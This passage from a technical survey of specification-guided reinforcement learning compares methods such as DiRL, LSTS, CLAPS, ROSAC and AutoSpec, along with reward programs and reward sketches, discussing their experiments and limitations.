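The bound holds for whichever path DiRL returns, but that path isn't always the best one. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path when each edge has a fixed weight. In DiRL, an edge's weight depends on the states from which the agent starts it, and so on how the agent got there. Suppose the agent runs on a battery and the route through key 2 nearly drains it. The last subtask succeeds only half the time after that route, compared with 95% of the time after the route through key 1. DiRL reaches the door most reliably through key 2, 72% of the time, so it trains the last policy only from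 low-battery states. The resulting plan succeeds 36% of the time, and DiRL misses the plan through key 1, which would succeed 43% of the time. Jothimurugan and colleagues accordingly describe the processing order as a heuristic. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning from specifications, notes a similar weakness in a method that searches an automaton with learned weights, which may not capture the best path.

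DiRL also uses the same path for every run, even if the best next subtask depends on where in a region the agent arrives. It trains each policy without regard to later subtasks, which can lead the agent into a trap (see the next section).

### Sixteen rooms and a robot arm

The main experiments take place in a square of 16 connected rooms with obstacles. The specifications are built from segments. In each segment, the agent must reach the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms by passing through either of the other two corners. The five specifications are half, one, two, three and four segments long, so the longest requires eight subtasks in a row.

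DiRL learned good policies for all five. None of the baselines got beyond the second. They included the original SPECTRL learner, a learner that uses temporal-logic scores, two that use reward machines, and R-AVI, which also combines planning with learned subtasks. R-AVI received DiRL's own graph as input, so having the graph was evidently not enough. R-AVI trains the edge policies repeatedly from changing starting states, whereas DiRL trains each at most once.

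The number of training steps that DiRL needed for a given success rate grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute this to each subtask taking about the same number of steps to learn. That is plausible for rooms of similar size, but longer sequences require each subtask to succeed more often. For an overall success rate of 90%, each of two subtasks in a row must succeed about 95% of the time, and each of eight about 98.7%. If the last few percent take many steps to learn, the total number of steps will grow faster than the number of edges.

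In the second environment, a simulated robot arm has to pick up a block and move it. One specification requires the arm to get near the block, hold it, lift it and bring it to the goal, in that order. Another fixes the goal in advance, and a third adds a choice between two pairs of destinations for the block. The arm's state has 25 dimensions, compared with two in the rooms environment. DiRL learned all three tasks, although the one with a choice took longer, and the baselines were ineffective.

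DiRL had a practical advantage in these tests because it assumes that training can restart from any state the agent has already visited. This is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a real robot. When it is impossible, Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest running the policies learned so far until the agent reaches the region where the next subtask begins, which adds steps to every practice attempt.

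### Spending less time on unpromising subtasks

DiRL users must decide in advance how long to train on each subtask. A budget that is enough for the hardest subtask wastes time on the easy ones and on those the agent will never learn. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed budget with an adaptive scheme, LSTS. A "teacher" algorithm repeatedly picks a subtask, and a "student" practices it for a short time. The teacher keeps a running average of the student's reward on each subtask and usually picks the one with the highest average, but sometimes picks at random.

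Once the student performs a subtask reliably and has stopped improving, LSTS adds the subtasks that follow it in the graph. It also discards every unfinished subtask that leads only to the vertex just reached. For example, if the student first learns to get from key 2 to the door, LSTS stops training it on the route from key 1. LSTS doesn't need to start the student in the middle of a task, since the student can get there from the beginning with the policies it has already learned.

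The main test was almost exactly the key-and-door task, with key 1 much farther from the door than key 2. Shukla and colleagues averaged the results over ten trials:

| Method | Interactions (millions) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTS, continuing into the next subtask | 2.45 | 95% |
| LSTS | 2.72 | 96% |
| DiRL with LSTS's stopping rule | 4.06 | 95% |
| DiRL | 5.47 | 94% |
| Four other methods | 50 | 0–5% |

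The first row is a variant that lets the student go straight on to the next subtask after completing one, without resetting the environment. Shukla and colleagues write that LSTS saves "orders of magnitude" of interactions compared with several methods, including DiRL, but in the table LSTS uses half as many interactions as DiRL. Comparison with the modified DiRL shows that about half of this saving comes from stopping when a subtask is learned, and the rest from choosing subtasks adaptively.

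LSTS also learned faster than the modified DiRL on two simulated robots, one that uses camera images to drive to a key and then a goal, and an arm that pushes two objects into place. In a search-and-rescue task with 24 possible orders of subtasks, LSTS reached 87% success after 8.6 million interactions, while four other methods, not including DiRL, stayed at 5% or below after 50 million.

LSTS is fast, but it can choose a less reliable path than DiRL. DiRL looks for the most reliable path, whereas LSTS accepts the first one whose subtasks all pass a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and the probabilities in the worked example, LSTS could choose key 1 and have a success rate of 43%. A threshold of 0.75 would rule out that path, but the user has to know to set it that high.

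### Proving that the subtasks succeed

DiRL and LSTS estimate a policy's success rate by running the policy. CLAPS, the method of Žikelić and colleagues that pairs a policy with a mathematical certificate, proves a lower bound on the probability of success for each edge of the abstract graph. The proof requires the equations that govern the environment's motion and the distribution of the random noise, neither of which DiRL needs.

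The certificate is a function $V$ that assigns each state a nonnegative number. Its value is at most 1 wherever the subtask can begin and at least some $\lambda > 1$ in every unsafe state. While the agent is outside the target and $V$ is at most $\lambda$, the expected value of $V$ must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step. Since $V$ can't fall below 0, the agent must eventually reach the target or enter a state where $V$ exceeds $\lambda$. Because $V$ starts at 1 or less and falls on average, the chance that it ever climbs to $\lambda$ is at most $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, the agent therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 90%.

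Žikelić and colleagues also proved a tighter bound, using the fact that $V$ can rise by only a limited amount in one step and so needs many steps to reach $\lambda$. In an example with typical values for their environment, this raises the certified probability at $\lambda = 100$ from 99% to 99.87%. Such small gains matter because the bounds along a path are multiplied together.

CLAPS processes the vertices in topological order. For each edge into a vertex, it looks for the highest probability it can certify and multiplies this by the certified probability of reaching the edge's source. It keeps the largest product as the vertex's own certified probability. If this is below the probability the user requires for the whole task, CLAPS ignores the edges that leave the vertex. A certificate covers every state in the source region, so its bound doesn't depend on the route the agent took there.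 This avoids the problem that makes DiRL's search order a heuristic.

The experiment used a two-dimensional environment with nine rooms and random noise. The underlying method couldn't certify anything when trained on the whole task at once. Žikelić and colleagues then split the task into moves between room centers and allowed four hours for each. CLAPS certified nine moves, with bounds from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best complete path had three moves, with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, for an overall guarantee of 33.0%. The real success rate may be much higher, since the agent never hit a wall in the plotted runs.

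### Several agents

*DistSPECTRL* (Eappen and Jagannathan, 2022) extends SPECTRL to tasks for multiple agents, such as a team of robots that must collect parts separately and then meet for an inspection. It uses two kinds of predicate. Local predicates concern one agent, such as "this robot is at P", and global predicates concern all of them, such as "every robot is at its place around Q". DistSPECTRL builds on SPECTRL's task monitor and does not use DiRL's graph search.

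A single monitor for the whole team would have to track every combination of the agents' progress. With six agents and three stages each, that makes 3⁶ = 729 combinations. DistSPECTRL gives each agent its own copy of the monitor, so there are only 18 monitor states in total.

Agents with separate monitors can make incompatible choices. If the program offers a choice between a local goal and a global one, the team fails when a single agent pursues the global goal and the others pursue local ones. DistSPECTRL therefore marks certain monitor states as synchronization states, including those with global goals and those where the program branches. An agent that reaches one waits for the others, and the team then takes the transition that the majority prefers. After training, the agents act on local information except when they vote or need to check a global predicate.

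With three agents in a two-dimensional plane, DistSPECTRL satisfied four specifications 97% to nearly 100% of the time. Without access to the monitor state, the same policies failed completely on two of the specifications. A centralized SPECTRL controller did about as well as DistSPECTRL on three of the four. In a task from the video game StarCraft II, eight agents had to retreat from the enemy and move back into shooting range three times. DistSPECTRL succeeded 87% of the time, while the centralized controller never succeeded.

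Distribution alone did not solve the problem of larger teams. When six agents had to reach a place individually and then gather at two others, both DistSPECTRL and the centralized controller scored zero. Eappen and Jagannathan raised DistSPECTRL's success rate to 94% by training small groups first and then merging them. On a ten-agent task with only global goals, however, the centralized controller reached 99%, compared with 97% for DistSPECTRL with this staged training and 72% without it.

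While these agents share one specification, *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent its own. The algorithm looks for policies where no agent can gain much by changing only its own policy, and among these it prefers those that serve the group as a whole.

### Reusing subtasks and limiting risk

Several newer learning algorithms try to reuse subtask policies on tasks the agent has not trained on. *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) trains the policies against an adversary that picks the order of the subtasks, so that the policies work in any order. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) also takes its subtasks from the edges of the abstract graph.

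In *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*, Subramanian, Roy and colleagues (2024) consider families of tasks that change in regular steps, such as moving a tower of blocks one block at a time. All tasks in a family have the same graph, with different regions at the vertices. For each edge, their algorithm, GenRL, learns a policy for the first task and a rule for turning one task's network weights into the next task's. In the experiments, the rule multiplied each weight by one learned number and added another. GenRL also learns which branch of the graph to take for each task.

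After training on the top four blocks of an eight-block tower, a simulated arm could move the remaining four without further training, which none of the comparison methods achieved. GenRL depends on the policies changing in a regular way. On a simple navigation task where the start and goal moved together, a single unchanging policy handled eight new cases, while GenRL handled only four. Subramanian and colleagues also say that scaling GenRL to higher-dimensional environments remains a challenge.

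*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) keeps the graph but changes what counts as the best path. DiRL treats a run that passes just beside the lava the same as one that stays well clear of it. Shabadi and Alur give each subtask a loss, such as how close the agent came to an obstacle, and take the worst of these as the loss for the run. They then score a path by its value-at-risk, which is the loss that, say, 90% of runs do not exceed.

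Their algorithm divides the allowed 10% of bad runs among the subtasks. It might allow 7% for a subtask beside the lava and 3% for one in an empty room, so the chance that either exceeds its limit is at most 10%. It works through the graph vertex by vertex to find a good division without examining every path separately. In tests that included adapted versions of DiRL's room and robot-arm tasks, it chose the same path as an exhaustive comparison. Because it uses edge policies that are already trained, it can choose a safer route but can't make any of the policies safer.

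## Where learning by subtasks breaks down

### Errors multiply

Because success rates multiply along a path, the rate for the whole task falls quickly as the number of subtasks grows. If an agent completes each of 20 subtasks 95% of the time, it completes the whole task only 36% of the time. At 99% each, the figure is 82%.

In one *SpecRLBench* test, agents had to visit sequences of 2 to 10 goals in a grid of letters. For three of the five methods, the success rate fell steadily as the sequences grew. Errors compounding from one goal to the next may not fully explain the drop, because the longer sequences were also less like the ones the agents had trained on.

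Because the subtasks' success rates multiply, a learner should find the weakest subtask and focus extra training there. Suppose 19 subtasks succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 15% of the time, for an overall success rate of 12%. Making the 19 perfect would raise the overall rate only to 15%, but getting the weak one to 60% would raise it to 50%.

Errors also matter less if the agent can try again. If a robot arm drops a block 5% of the time but can always pick it up and make a second, independent attempt, the success rate of that subtask rises to 99.75%. Twenty such subtasks in a row would all succeed 95% of the time. Retrying isn't possible after a failure the agent can't recover from, such as stepping on lava.

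### Subtasks that ignore what comes next

Some ways of completing a subtask make the next one harder or even impossible, and a policy that learns only the current subtask doesn't learn to avoid them. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with a small grid world in which one-way conveyor belts lead into two rooms. Both rooms contain a parcel, but the hammer is in one and the wrench is in the other. The task is either "parcel, then hammer" or "parcel, then wrench", with equal probability. A learner given only the first subtask sees "get a parcel" in both cases, so it has to guess the room and succeeds at most 50% of the time.

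DiRL could fail here even with a single, known task. Its policy for `achieve parcel` earns full reward in either room, so if the parcel in the wrong room is easier to reach, the agent may go there every time and never get the hammer. An author who knows the map and anticipates the problem can prevent it by writing `(achieve parcel_a or achieve parcel_b) ; achieve hammer`, which gives each room its own vertex in the graph.

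Abate and colleagues instead give the policy information about later subtasks. Their method, SemLTL, tracks the part of the temporal-logic formula that the agent still has to satisfy, and gives the policy a list of numbers computed from it. Some of these numbers measure how much each event would advance the task right now. They are the same for both parcel tasks, so they don't help with the choice of room. Other numbers describe pairs of events. For "parcel" and "hammer", SemLTL works out what would remain after the agent gets a parcel, lists sets of events that would satisfy the remainder if they occurred at every step, and computes the fraction of these sets that contain "hammer". This fraction is 1 in the hammer task and 0 in the wrench task, so the policy can distinguish the tasks before the agent steps on a belt. SemLTL quickly learned the best policy with these numbers, but stayed at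 50% without them.

SemLTL also handles large formulas, because it builds each state of the automaton only when a run reaches it. Abate and colleagues tested it on a family of tasks whose automata averaged more than 1,000 states. It built about seven states per run and succeeded 91% of the time in a letter grid and 79% in a robot navigation world. LTL2Action, an older method that gives the policy an encoding of the whole remaining formula, succeeded 12% and 39% of the time. DeepLTL, which examines all the useful paths through the automaton in advance, did not choose an action within ten minutes, but it did as well as SemLTL on small tasks.

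*Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* applies the same idea to SPECTRL. In its example, a robot must visit a red ball and then a blue one, and needs a key from the first room to open a door on the way. A policy trained only to reach the red ball leaves the key behind, and the robot has to go back for it. The paper adds a planner that predicts a compressed form of the state after each possible subtask. The planner uses these predictions to pick the next subtask and estimate the reward for the rest of the task. The policy that carries out the subtask also receives a description of the later goals. When it finishes a subtask, it learns from the planner's estimate if that is higher than its own, so it gets credit for finishing in a good position for the rest of the task.

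This method earned more reward than separately trained subtask policies in most tests and learned faster than LTL2Action. In one simple environment, where the subtasks had little effect on each other, the separate policies did best.

### Training against the worst order

A policy can also prepare for later subtasks without knowing what they are. In their work on robust subtask learning, Jothimurugan and colleagues treat training as a zero-sum game between the agent and an adversary. The agent chooses the actions within each subtask. Whenever it completes one, the adversary chooses the next subtask to minimize the agent's total reward.

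Let $V(s, \sigma)$ be the reward the agent can expect if it starts subtask $\sigma$ in state $s$. Finishing a subtask in state $s$ is then worth

$$\min_{\sigma} V(s, \sigma).$$

Suppose a racing car can leave a curve in two ways. Leaving at an angle has a value of 9 if the next segment is straight and 2 if it is a sharp right turn. Leaving parallel to the track has values of 7 and 6. The algorithm, ROSAC, trains the agent for the worst next subtask, so it compares the minimums, 2 and 6, and the car learns to straighten out before the end of the curve. ROSAC finds the worst next subtask using the agent's own value estimates, so it doesn't have to train a separate adversary. For environments with finitely many states and actions, Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that a simpler version converges to the optimal solution of the game between the agent and an adversary that picks the next subtask.

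ROSAC beat four other methods in two environments, both on random test sequences and on sequences chosen by a search for the hardest ones. In one environment, a robot had to leave five rooms in a row through prescribed exits. In the other, a simulated racing car had to drive through up to 25 track segments of five types.

One of the losing methods trained each subtask from the states where earlier policies had finished, much as DiRL does. Its policies still left the agent in bad positions. In the rooms, the agent sometimes went through the left half of an exit, which made it hard to reach the right exit of the next room. Training from realistic starting states doesn't solve this problem if nothing rewards a policy for where it finishes.

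Another test in the rooms environment used random training sequences, but the policies still learned from the worst-case values. These policies also performed well, though they needed more experience. This suggests that ROSAC's advantage comes more from the worst-case values than from training on hard sequences.

Robust training works only if some way of finishing a subtask leaves the agent ready for every possible next one. For example, a car that exits a curve pointing along the track is ready for any segment. In the conveyor-belt world, no room is good for both tasks. An adversary that chooses the next task after the agent has picked up a parcel can always require the tool in the other room, so the policy needs the next subtask as an input.

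### Goal regions with traps in them

In an example from *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, an agent has to pass through a middle region to reach its goal, but part of that region is a trap it can't leave. Reaching the trap counts as completing the first subtask but makes the second impossible. The specification correctly describes success, since a trapped agent never satisfies it, but it guides learning poorly.

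The paper's framework, AutoSpec, runs an existing learner such as DiRL, finds edges of the abstract graph with low success rates, and uses recorded runs to repair them. It tries four repairs, starting with the one that changes the graph least:

1. SeqRefine shrinks the target region to the part that earlier runs have reached. It also forbids the area where unsafe runs ended.
2. AddRefine places a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs, which splits a long subtask into two shorter ones.
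3. PastRefine compares the states where successful and failed runs of the subtask began, draws a flat boundary between them, and keeps the successful side.
4. OrRefine looks for other vertices in the graph that already lead to the target, and adds an edge so that the agent can take a detour through them.

In the example, runs of the second subtask that begin in the trap always fail, so AutoSpec can cut the trap out of the middle region. The first policy must then reach the rest of that region.

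The paper proves that any run that satisfies the repaired specification also satisfies the original. SeqRefine and PastRefine only shrink the sets of states that the agent may use, a waypoint adds a requirement, and a detour must respect the original edge's safety condition throughout. AutoSpec therefore can't raise the success rate by dropping part of the task. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the repaired task is easier, or even possible. A specification that no run can satisfy would also meet the theorem's condition, so AutoSpec has to train on each repair and measure whether it helps.

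AutoSpec can also miss a repair that exists. The paper argues that no algorithm can always avoid this while keeping the guarantee, because the problem is undecidable. Even for a fixed policy, no general procedure can decide whether the policy reaches a region with at least a given probability. For example, a continuous state can encode a computer's memory in the digits of a number, so deciding whether the agent reaches the goal can require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. The argument concerns environments in general, and in a finite grid world with known transition probabilities, an algorithm can compute the exact maximum probability of reaching a region. In practice, AutoSpec is more likely to fail because it has too little data.

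The paper tested the repairs separately in a nine-room world:

| Repair | Problem | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine, target | part of the goal region is blocked off | 15% | 85% |
| SeqRefine, forbidden area | the shortest route uses a dangerous narrow passage | 30% | 75% |
| AddRefine | the route is too long for one policy | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | the goal is out of reach from part of the source region | 40% | 80% |

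In the test of OrRefine, the direct route never succeeded, but a detour through another region did. These tests favored the repairs, since each world contained exactly the problem that the repair was designed for. A repair can also make another subtask harder. PastRefine makes one subtask easier by giving the previous one a smaller target, so the success rate for the whole task is a better measure than the rate for one edge.

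A harder test used five random worlds with 100 rooms each. Each pair of neighboring rooms had a door with probability one half, and the regions were placed at random. DiRL alone completed the task about 20% of the time, and DiRL with AutoSpec about 60%, though the paper's appendix puts the latter at about 50%. In four of the five worlds, the main bottleneck was a single subtask that led out of a central region. It succeeded 10–15% of the time before the repairs and 50–70% after. In some worlds, that route stayed blocked and the agent learned to use another. AutoSpec raised the average running time from about 240 seconds to about 390.

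The algorithm as stated keeps a repair only if the edge's success rate afterward exceeds a threshold, which was 99% in all of the paper's experiments. Many repaired edges fell well short of 99%, so the experiments must also have kept partial improvements.

AutoSpec failed when combined with LSTS, which chooses adaptively which subtask to practice. On a fixed 100-room task, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from almost 0% to about 60%. But LSTS spread its practice over many subtasks and never completed those that led to the last three regions. Without successful runs of those subtasks, AutoSpec had no midpoints to use for a waypoint and no good starting states to separate from bad ones. A learner that is efficient on a well-written specification, as LSTS was in the key-and-door test, can therefore be a poor choice for repairing a bad one.

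### Restarts and fixed routes

DiRL assumes that training can restart from any visited state, which saves a lot of experience on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 subtasks of equal length, and each needs the same number of practice attempts. With restarts, an attempt at the last subtask takes only that subtask's steps. Without them, the agent must first complete the other 19. Training on all 20 subtasks then takes 10.5 times as many steps, even if the earlier policies never fail. If each earlier policy succeeds 95% of the time, only 38% of attempts reach the last subtask.

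ROSAC, like LSTS, doesn't need restarts, because it plays through sequences of subtasks from the beginning. Jothimurugan and colleagues also describe a version that trains all the subtasks in parallel. This version does need restarts, because it starts each subtask from a stored collection of states, and it performed somewhat worse.

DiRL's fixed route can also lower the success rate. For example, an agent might reach a junction with a full battery half the time and a low battery otherwise. A long route to the goal succeeds 90% of the time with a full battery and 30% with a low one, while a short but difficult route succeeds 60% of the time in both cases. An agent that always takes the same route succeeds 60% of the time, whichever route it is. An agent that takes the long route when its battery is full and the short route when it is low succeeds 75% of the time.

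Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of DiRL and leave it to future work. The implicit planner is one possible solution, because it chooses each subtask based on the current state. However, DiRL's lower bound on the success probability applies to a fixed path, and the implicit planner has no comparable guarantee.

### Someone has to supply the predicates

All these methods require a way to test whether a predicate such as "the arm is holding the block" is true. In a simulator, a programmer can do this with a few lines of code that read the exact positions of the arm and the block. A robot that has only camera images needs a detector, and building one for every predicate may be more work than writing the specification. The racing-car experiments, for example, assumed that the controller could detect when the car had finished a segment.

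*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains the detectors on a small set of recorded trajectories, labelled with the predicates that are true at each step. A user can then write any reward machine with these predicates. The agent computes its own rewards by running the machine on the detectors' output, without access to the true rewards.

The agent also uses the same recordings for reward shaping. It learns a value function for each predicate and each negated predicate, which estimates how close the agent is to making it true. It combines these values much as SPECTRL combines scores, taking the higher value for "or" and the lower for "and". To value a step of the reward machine, it multiplies the value for that step's condition by an estimate of the reward that follows. With $n$ predicates, the agent needs only $2n$ value functions, however many tasks the user writes.

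The combined values can be wrong. An agent between a red circle and a green triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, but the nearest red triangle may be far away. Li and colleagues use the values only as potentials for reward shaping, so these errors can slow learning but don't change the best policy. Errors in the detectors are more serious, because they change which behavior earns the reward.

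The experiments used a grid world of colored shapes, which the agent saw as images, and a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. In the grid world, the recordings came from an agent that moved at random. On a task that required visiting red, green and blue triangles in order, the trained agent succeeded every time, while agents that imitated the recordings succeeded about 5% of the time or less. For the arm, a person controlled the robot and touched at most one box per recording, but the agent still learned to pick up all three boxes in a given order. On a task that required finding the green box, opening a drawer if necessary, and lifting the box, the agent scored 0.61 out of 1. Without the shaping, it scored zero on all three arm tasks.

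This approach requires people to label data instead of programming detectors. In the experiments, a hand-written program supplied the labels, although people could have done so. Li and colleagues also warn that the predicates can be ambiguous, and that an agent may then pursue something its user didn't intend. Learned rewards can also be badly wrong. One method they used for comparison learned to predict the reward for each whole task directly, and with the robot arm its policy earned a high predicted reward but almost no actual reward.

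### Specifications the agent has not seen

An agent that can combine subtasks should also be able to carry out new specifications without further training. *SpecRLBench* tests this with 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments. All five methods did worse on unfamiliar specifications in almost every comparison. In a world of colored zones, DeepLTL's success rate fell from 84% to 71%, and LTL2Action's from 58% to 4%. GenZ-LTL did best, succeeding on 94–100% of runs with unfamiliar specifications, even though its policy is given only the current subgoal. Short-sightedness may do less harm here than on the conveyor belts, because the zones and letters are in random places and the agent can usually recover from a poor choice. It also helps that a new specification often consists of familiar subgoals, whereas a policy that takes the whole formula as input gets one unlike any it trained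 on. GenZ-LTL is also the only one of the five that explicitly models safety constraints, so some of its lead may come from that. Its success rate still fell as the specifications became longer and required the agent to avoid more regions.

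## Reward functions written as programs, and sketches with numbers left to learn

With SPECTRL and Inkling, the author defines success and a compiler derives the rewards. An author can also write the rewards directly, as in the hand-written function for the key-and-door task. That function used only the latest event, but a reward program can use the whole trajectory so far to count events, compare counts and check what happened earlier.

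### What a program can remember

Suppose a warehouse robot may take boxes off a shelf but must put back as many as it took before it leaves. A reward program for this takes a few lines:

```python
def reward(trajectory):
    taken    = count("took a box", trajectory)
    returned = count("put back a box", trajectory)
    if latest_event(trajectory) == "left the room":
        return 1 if taken > 0 and taken == returned else 0
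    return 0
```

No reward machine can apply this rule to every number of boxes. A machine has a fixed number of states, so two different counts, say 3 boxes and 8, must leave it in the same state. From then on, it gives the same rewards for the same events. If it rewards a robot that took 3 and put back 3, it also rewards one that took 8 and put back 3. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the abstract version of this task, in which the agent must observe A some number of times and then B the same number of times.

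Real runs have a limited length, so a large enough machine always exists, but it may be impractically large. Suppose the agent gets a reward only the first time it opens each door. With 20 doors, the machine needs a state for every set of doors already opened, which is $2^{20}$ or about a million states, while a program can keep a list of the opened doors.

Several formalisms lie between the two. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to a reward machine. Each transition can change the counters and test whether they are zero, and with two counters such a machine can in principle carry out any computation. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack instead, which is enough for nested structures such as matching brackets. Donnelly and colleagues use RML, a language for monitoring running software, which can store a value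 from one event and use it later. For example, an RML program can require an agent that has moved north to move back south by the same distance, whatever that distance was.

In one of Donnelly and colleagues' experiments, the agent read a number from 1 to 10 and later had to visit a letter that many times. Agents with the RML reward learned the task for every number, while those with counting automata failed above 3. But the experimenters had defined the automata's input events only up to 3, so the result reflects how much an author has to write out, not what the automata can compute. Donnelly and colleagues also state that a counting automaton must grow in proportion to $M$ to check whether a count has reached $M$. Under Bester and colleagues' definition, though, a transition can add any whole number to a counter, so a machine of fixed size can load the counter with $M$, count down and test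 for zero.

The extra memory makes learning harder. To make the reward Markov, the agent's state has to include whatever the program stores, and an unlimited counter gives infinitely many states, so the usual convergence guarantees for table-based learning no longer apply. Hiding the memory from the agent is worse. When Donnelly and colleagues tested an earlier system that did this, the agent failed to learn reliably even with the number fixed at 1.

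### Scoring the games people invent

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) uses goals invented by people to find out what a goal language needs. Participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, then each wrote a description of a single-player game and its scoring system. This produced 98 usable games, mostly about throwing, stacking or arranging things.

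The researchers translated the games by hand into a domain-specific language. They started from PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and extended the grammar whenever they met a game it couldn't express. A program has a section for how to play and one for scoring, and optional sections for preparing the room and ending the game. A game of throwing balls into a bin might read:

```
(:constraints
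  (preference throwIn
    (exists (?b - ball ?h - hexagonal_bin)
      (then
        (once (agent_holds ?b))
        (hold (and (not (agent_holds ?b)) (in_motion ?b)))
        (once (and (not (in_motion ?b)) (in ?h ?b)))))))
(:terminal (>= (count throwIn) 10))
(:scoring (count throwIn))
```

The operator `once` requires a condition to be true in a single state, and `hold` requires it to be true in every state until the next condition takes over. `then` chains these conditions without gaps. For example, the player must hold a ball, then the ball must move freely, and then it must come to rest in the bin. `hold-while` also requires other events to happen in order during the hold, such as the ball touching a wall on its way.

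The scoring section can do arithmetic on several kinds of counts. `count` gives a point for each success, `count-once-per-objects` gives one for each combination of objects, and `count-unique-positions` counts only successes in new places. An ordinary reward machine can give one point per throw without storing a total, because the return adds up the points, but it must count to ten to end the game after ten throws. Counting only new places requires a record of all earlier ones, and no finite automaton can keep that record in a continuous room.

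Davidson and colleagues found 126 different temporal expressions in the games, counting those that differed only in their objects as the same. The five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, but half of the 126 appeared only once. A fixed set of objectives, like Inkling's five, would therefore miss much of what people came up with. The real variety may be greater, since the researchers left out six games as unclear and two as too complex to model.

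They also built a generator of new games. It scores a program with a weighted sum of 89 features, such as the program's size and whether its parts refer to the same objects. To learn the weights, it compares each human game with 1,024 corrupted copies, each made by regrowing a random piece of the program from the grammar. An evolutionary search then mutates and recombines programs, sorts them into 2,000 cells by the kinds of play they contain, and keeps the best-scoring program in each cell.

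A hundred people rated a sample of games on seven questions, such as how fun and how human-like they were. Generated games from the same cells as human games did not differ significantly from the human games on any of the seven. Games from cells without a human example seemed less understandable, less fun and less human-like. Raters agreed only weakly, which makes small differences hard to detect. They read descriptions that GPT-4 had written from the programs, even for the human games, so the comparison does not measure how people word their goals.

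Davidson and colleagues use the programs to model human goals and leave training agents on such goals to future work. Their interpreter runs a program on a recorded trajectory and returns its score, and they used it on 382 recordings of participants playing in the room. For 76% of the generated games, every component occurred somewhere in these recordings. The separate parts of those games are therefore feasible, but an agent would still have to learn a game from a score that may stay at zero until the first successful throw.

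### A sketch for the key and the door

The numbers in a reward function determine what an agent learns and how fast. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) lets a designer leave uncertain numbers blank by writing a reward sketch, a program with holes in their place. The designer also adds constraints on the holes. A learning algorithm then fills the holes using a few expert demonstrations.

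Their sketch for MiniGrid's *Door Key* task has five holes. In Python, shortened to return only the latest reward, it looks roughly like this:

```python
def reward(traj):
    event    = latest_event(traj)
    unlocked = count("unlock door", traj) > 0
    if event == "reach goal":  return h1
    if event == "unlock door": return h2
    if event == "close door":
        return 0 if h3 * count("close door", traj) + h2 < 0 else h3
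    if event == "pick up key": return 0 if unlocked else h4
    if event == "drop key":    return 0 if unlocked else h5
    return 0
```

The rule for closing the door stops applying the penalty before its total exceeds the reward for unlocking. With 0.5 for unlocking and −0.1 for closing, the agent can be penalized at most five times. Without this limit, an agent that keeps opening and closing the door early in training might learn to avoid it altogether.

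| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| h1 is at least as large as every other hole | the goal earns the most |
| h2 is at least as large as h3, h4 and h5 | unlocking the door comes second |
| h3 ≤ 0 | closing the door never pays |
| h2 + h3 ≥ 0 | closing it once costs no more than unlocking it earned |
| h4 + h5 ≤ 0 | picking up the key and dropping it never pays |

(The paper prints the fourth inequality the other way round, which contradicts its own description.)

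The last constraint prevents the agent from accumulating reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. With plausible rewards of +1 for picking up the key, −0.5 for dropping it and 10 for reaching the goal, an agent that repeats this cycle gains 0.5 every two steps. Over 100 steps it gains 25, far more than the reward for the goal. Unlocking the door ends these gains, so the agent also has a reason never to unlock it.

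If the two numbers must sum to zero or less, the penalty for dropping the key is at least 1, and the agent gains nothing by repeatedly dropping it and picking it up. This remains true with discounting. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhou and Li used, an agent that drops its key loses 1 and gets back only 0.99 by picking it up on the next step.

Potential-based shaping would rule out every such cycle, whereas a constraint rules out only the cycles the author has thought of. But a constraint leaves the author free to write rewards that don't come from a potential.

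### Learning the numbers from demonstrations

A demonstration contains states and actions but no rewards. Zhou and Li therefore assume that the expert behaves well according to some completed version of the sketch, and look for the version that best explains the demonstrations. If $l(\tau)$ is the total reward that program $l$ gives to trajectory $\tau$, they model the probability of the trajectory as

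$$p(\tau \mid l) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{l(\tau)},$$

where $p(\tau)$ reflects only how the environment behaves. If two runs are equally likely in this respect and one earns 2 more than the other, it is $e^2$ or about 7.4 times as probable. Good hole values make the expert's runs probable and other runs improbable.

The program contains if-statements, so the algorithm can't simply follow a gradient through it to better hole values. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over the values instead, with a mean and a variance for each hole, and repeats these steps:

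1. The agent plays. The likeliest program, which has the mean value in every hole, rewards its runs, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy.
2. The algorithm draws 16 sets of hole values from the Gaussian and computes the rewards that each would have given for the same runs.
3. A discriminator learns to tell the agent's steps from the expert's.
4. The Gaussian shifts towards hole values that make the discriminator guess wrong. A heavy penalty applies if its mean violates a constraint.

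The discriminator contains a neural network that computes its own reward $f$ for each step. It puts the probability that a step came from the expert at

$$\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + e^{l}},$$

where $l$ is now the program's reward for that step. If the program gives the same reward as the network everywhere, this is always one half, and the discriminator is reduced to guessing.

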